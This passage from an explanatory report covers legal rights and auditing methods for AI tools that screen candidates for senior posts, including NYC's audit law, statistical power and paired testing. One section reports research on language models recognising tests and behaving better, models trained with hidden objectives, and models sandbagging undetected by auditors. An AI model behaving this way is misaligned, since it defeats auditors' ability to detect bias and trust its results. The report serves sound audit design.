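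The act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would not cover a model built only for security clearances, but it would probably cover a general recruitment tool that a defence ministry also used to recruit accountants.

### Does protection weaken as power grows?

Protection weakens with power in some cases but not all. Policy-level appointees and directors have fewer rights than ordinary applicants. US age discrimination law also lets companies force some senior executives to retire at 65 if their pension is large enough, but forbids forced retirement for most other workers.

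A rejected clearance applicant gets a written explanation and an appeal, and an officer can ask for a new promotion board. Both are more than most people get when an ordinary employer turns them down. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers ministers' appointments to many public offices, so a rejected candidate for head of the energy regulator could bring a discrimination claim. The Act doesn't cover political offices such as that of minister.

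A rejected candidate's rights to an explanation and an appeal seem to depend more on how the choice is made than on how much power the post carries. They are weakest when an elected leader picks people she trusts, when shareholders vote, or when the reasons are secret.

### Should the exemption cover the tool?

There are good reasons to protect these choices. Voters elect a governor to carry out a programme, and she can't do that with advisers she distrusts. If a court could second-guess each appointment, judges would end up choosing her cabinet. Shareholders own the company, and a board candidate has no claim to their votes. Explaining a security clearance decision could reveal an informant.

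These reasons apply much less strongly to the software. A governor who had to disclose that a model ranked her applicants, and by what criteria, could still appoint whomever she liked. She might object that the criteria reveal her political plans, or that disclosure would invite lawsuits. But a model can also rank applicants in ways she never asked for, such as by placing older candidates lower, and her freedom to choose is no reason to keep that secret. It may even reduce her freedom by removing people she would have wanted. Shareholders have a similar interest in knowing how a company found its nominees.

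Secrecy is a better reason to limit what candidates learn than to avoid scrutiny altogether. An agency could withhold the details of an alert from an applicant and still let an inspector with a security clearance examine the model. It could usually also tell the applicant that software was involved, unless even that would help someone evade the checks.

According to Maatman and colleagues, the judge in the Workday case held that the company's liability under California law rests on its own conduct and does not depend on whether its customers are liable. A candidate might someday use that reasoning against a vendor whose client is exempt, though no court has yet applied it that way.

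### People who never knew there was a decision

All these rights work badly for someone the software left off a longlist. She didn't apply, so she gets no rejection letter, and a time limit of 45 or 180 days may run out before she hears the post was open. Even ordinary applicants often don't know that an employer used AI, and experts cite this as one reason there are few lawsuits, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

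The GDPR comes closest to a solution. An organisation that collects data about someone from another source must normally tell her within a month, and she can ask any organisation whether it holds data about her. An executive in Paris could therefore find out that a search firm had scored and rejected her. But the firm might claim an exception to the duty to notify, on the grounds that contacting thousands of people would take disproportionate effort. And if its software had searched for the wrong job title and never found her, the firm could truthfully tell her that it held no data about her.

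## Can audits detect a preference when few posts are filled?

An audit could reveal a preference even if the rejected candidates never learn that software assessed them. The usual audit compares how often different groups pass a screening step. This can work for a company with thousands of applicants, but an institution that fills a few senior posts a year rarely has enough cases. Auditors can instead test the model itself, though each method of testing can also miss a preference.

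### The usual audit

Suppose software screens 100 men and 100 women for a leadership programme and passes 50 of the men and 38 of the women. The impact ratio is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, which is 38% / 50%, or 0.76. That is below the 0.8 threshold in US guidelines, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

A low ratio can also arise by chance, so auditors often add a test of statistical significance. Bommasani and colleagues used this one:

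z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the share of all candidates who passed. If z is at least 1.96, a fair process would produce a gap that large no more than about 5% of the time. In the example, z is only 1.71, so the low ratio could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 men, 1,000 women and the same selection rates, z would be 5.4.

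Even a significant gap may reflect differences in experience. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" An impact ratio can be a reason to ask that question, but answering it requires other evidence.

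### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first place to require such audits of commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary with impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with very low ratios.

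Under the city's rules, an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A board that gave the score and the interview equal weight would not need one. The rules also define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific post, which leaves out an outside executive whom a search firm finds and approaches.

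Few employers have published audit results. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black could find only five companies' results about two months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell which, and the researchers call this "null compliance".

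An employer with a bad audit result also has a reason to hide it. Publishing the audit could help someone bring a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

*Auditing the Audits* covers all 116 audits that Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) could find up to November 2024. Of these, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8, always for race or for race combined with sex. None dealt only with promotion, and 62% didn't identify the jobs involved, so we can learn very little about senior posts from them.

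Missing data makes even the good results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some candidates had not given their race or sex. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass, a ratio of 0.9, but the tool also screened 40 people of unknown sex. If all 40 were women who passed, the women's rate would be higher than the men's. If all 40 were women who failed, the women's rate would be 45 out of 140 and the ratio would be 0.64. Using this kind of worst case, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed the missing people were distributed like the rest.

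The city did little to check any of this. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the department. The department had received very few complaints. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that it often failed to consult the city's own technology experts.

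The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect tougher enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools. It's unclear whether these changes have led to any cases under Local Law 144, since many of the department's recent initiatives concern prices and subscriptions.

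Connecticut's new rules draw on New York's law but require notices rather than audits. Cunningham and Witt point out that Connecticut courts may still consider an employer's own bias testing when someone sues, which gives employers some reason to test.

### Why outcome audits fail at the top

Suppose two groups of candidates are equally numerous and equally able, but one gets 60% of the appointments. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this (known as 80% power), using the usual 5% level of significance. The number of appointments needed is:

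n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The table shows how the answer changes with the size of the preference, and how long an institution filling ten posts a year would wait.

| Favoured group's true share | Appointments needed | Years at ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 78 |
| 60% | 194 | 19 |
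| 70% | 47 | 5 |
| 80% | 20 | 2 |

Many institutions fill fewer than 194 senior posts in a decade. An institution that filled 40 would have about a one in five chance of detecting the 60–40 preference. It would probably also have changed its software several times by its 194th appointment, so the figures would mix the preferences of different models.

The four-fifths rule doesn't help, because its results are almost random with so few cases. With 20 appointments, a fair process would give one group at least 12 about half the time, and even a 12–8 split fails the rule, since its ratio of 0.67 is below 0.8. A process with a real 60–40 preference would pass about a third of the time. The city's own worked example has the same problem. Seven of 17 Native American women pass, for an impact ratio of 0.79, and one more pass would have raised it to 0.90.

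An auditor could look at an earlier step, where there are more people. Ten competitions with 200 applicants each provide 2,000 screening decisions. But for tools that give scores, New York's method compares the share of each group that scores above the median, and senior selection is much stricter. The bonus of 0.2 standard deviations in the earlier arithmetic would give a ratio of about 0.85 at the median, which passes. If only the top 1% got through, the same bonus would give a ratio of about 0.60.

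These audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity. A model that preferred party loyalists, or people who never contradict a superior, could have perfect impact ratios. Ideology and temperament would be hard to add because institutions seldom record them for every applicant. A government that began asking applicants about their politics could also create a worse problem than the one it was investigating.

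### Paired tests on thousands of files

An auditor who can run the tool herself doesn't have to wait for appointments. New York's rules let employers use made-up test data when they have too few real cases, but set no standard for that data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used randomly generated scores in place of the tool's own, so no one could learn anything about the tool from it.

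Paired tests are a better use of made-up data, because they run the real tool. Only the pairs where one version passes and the other fails are informative. About 6% of pairs had split results in tests Gao and colleagues ran on an older model. An auditor would need 194 such pairs, or about 3,200 pairs in total at that rate, to detect that one version passes in 60% of them and the other in 40%. Scoring both files in every pair would cost less than $70 at the price Anzenberg and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o in 2025, about $10.50 per 1,000 files.

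This test is far more sensitive than counting appointments. If the two versions get different results in 6% of pairs, and 60% of those differences favor one version, their pass rates differ by only 1.2 percentage points. The auditor can also test traits that no institution records, such as which party's administration a candidate served under.

The auditor needs access to the tool as the institution has set it up, with the same instructions, files and cut-off. Karvonen and Marks found that testing the underlying model with a simple prompt isn't enough.

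Unrealistic files can hide a preference too. An auditor can easily change the name on an accountant's résumé, but a general's file mentions units, operations and colleagues that all have to fit together. If the auditor changes an officer's sex from male to female in the file but leaves the superiors' descriptions unchanged, the audit won't detect a preference that depends on how superiors describe women.

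Language models can sometimes recognise a test, and may then behave better than usual. Five hundred files with the same career and different names would obviously look like a test. To make the test harder to recognise, the auditor can score each file in a separate session and mix some test files with real applications, as long as she removes them before anyone draws up the shortlist. Her result also applies only to the version she tested, so a vendor's update can make it out of date.

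### Replaying old applications

An auditor can also run the tool on applications from past competitions. These are real files, so they are less likely to look artificial. The auditor needs the stored applications, permission to use them, a working copy of the tool and some record of the candidates' traits. The Army could do this with AutoCSL, since it kept race, gender and branch data to check the results.

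Anzenberg and colleagues' test of language models was a replay of this kind, and it shows that even a large replay can be inconclusive for small groups. GPT-4o's lowest racial impact ratio was 0.77, with a margin of error of plus or minus 0.07, so the true figure could have been above or below 0.8.

Replay is particularly useful when a vendor updates a model. Before switching, the institution can run both versions on the same 2,000 old files to see who would have gained or lost a place. If most of the people who lost places had spent their careers abroad, officials could ask why before the update affected anyone. They wouldn't need to record candidates' traits in advance, because they could read the files whose outcomes changed. But language models can score the same file differently on different days, so officials would first have to run the old version twice to see how many outcomes change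 without an update.

A replay can't show which version chose better people, because outcomes are known only for those who were appointed (the selective labels problem). It can also mislead if the model's training data included the outcome. For example, a language model given the old file of someone who later became a famous ambassador may score her highly because its training text described her success. Removing her name might not prevent this if her career is distinctive enough to identify her.

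### Pooling results across institutions

Twenty agencies that each fill ten senior posts a year together make 200 appointments, enough to detect a 60–40 preference in about a year. They would have to use the same tool with similar settings and give one auditor their records of everyone considered. A national audit office could be that auditor more easily than a vendor, which may have a commercial interest in the result.

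Pooling results across agencies can hide opposing preferences. If the tools at half the agencies favoured career officials 60–40 and the tools at the other half favoured outsiders by the same margin, the combined figures would look even. Bommasani and colleagues found disparities in many individual positions that the vendor's pooled analysis had not shown.

When an auditor tests each position separately, some fair tools will fail by chance. When Bommasani and colleagues corrected for the large number of tests, the share of positions with a disparity against Black applicants fell from 17.6% to 10.6%. An auditor should therefore report the pooled result, the result for each position and how much those results vary.

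New York's law doesn't require such a breakdown. An employer can rely on data pooled from many users of a tool, and doesn't have to contribute any of its own if it has never used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit. Several large employers seemed to have posted results from the same analysis.

### Looking inside the model

An auditor who has the weights of a simple statistical model can see what it rewards, but may not realise that a harmless-looking phrase stands for something else, such as a branch of the army.

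Nobody can read a language model's billions of weights in this way, so researchers look for patterns in its internal activity that correspond to a trait. Tam found such a pattern for political party, but finding one doesn't show that the model uses it to rank candidates. To check, an auditor can suppress the pattern and see whether the ranking changes. Karvonen and Marks did something similar for race and gender, which removed most of the gaps in interview rates that their realistic prompts had produced. An auditor who wants to do this needs the model's weights, which the big commercial developers rarely share, and has to know which trait to look for.

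*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four teams could find a model's hidden goal without being told what it was. The model had been trained to give answers that its automated grader would score highly, even where the grader's scoring was plainly mistaken. Three teams found the goal by examining the training data, studying the model's internal activity and questioning it in unusual ways. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed.

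The result is encouraging for auditors with full access, but the researchers had planted one goal and the teams had good reason to think there was something to find. Later work suggests that such audits are not yet reliable. When Anthropic had AI agents repeat the investigation, a single agent usually missed the goal, though combining many agents' findings helped. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute trained some models to hide their abilities, and a team of auditors couldn't reliably tell which ones.

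A planted preference in a screening model might be easier to find, because the auditor knows that it must eventually affect the rankings. It would be much harder to find if it applied only to a few posts or to an unusual kind of person. An auditor who saw only the model's answers and found nothing would have weak evidence that the model had no planted preference.

### An example audit

A government could audit the tool that shortlists candidates for head of its energy regulator as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

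| Part of the audit | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Tool | Tests a language model that scores applications from 0 to 100 and passes the top 5% |
| Traits | Varies sex, race, age, university, career in government or business, party of past administrations served, caution about AI, and which AI model wrote the application |
| Pairs | Runs 5,300 for each trait, or 42,400 in total |
| Log | Keeps the model version, full instructions, both files, both scores, the cut-off, and any changes staff made to the real shortlist |
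| Who sees the result | Sends it to the selection panel, the minister and a legislative committee on the same day, and publishes a summary |
| What triggers a halt | Stops the tool if one version wins more than 58% of the pairs that change, if the vendor updates the model, or if the log has gaps |

The number of pairs is higher than 3,200 because the audit tests eight traits. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fair tool would fail at least one about a third of the time. To keep the overall chance near 5%, the auditor needs a stricter threshold for each trait, which raises the number of pairs that must change from 194 to about 317. Scoring all the files would cost roughly $900 at the GPT-4o price. Writing realistic files would cost much more. The auditor would also need many different careers, since 5,300 variations on a few would tend to repeat the same result.

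She should choose files that score close to the cut-off, because a very strong or very weak candidate will get the same result whatever the trait. The vendor should see the results but not the files, because it could use the files to adjust the model to pass this particular test.

Before the audit, the panel would have to write down which preferences it wants. If the criteria call for private-sector experience, a higher score for business careers isn't a fault, and the auditor would check only whether the advantage is larger than the panel intended. The panel would find it harder to explain why the tool marked down people who had served under the other party.

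The 58% limit is strict, since a gap of about one percentage point could be enough to stop a tool. But small preferences can add up, and stopping the tool for one competition would add only a few days of reading for the panel.
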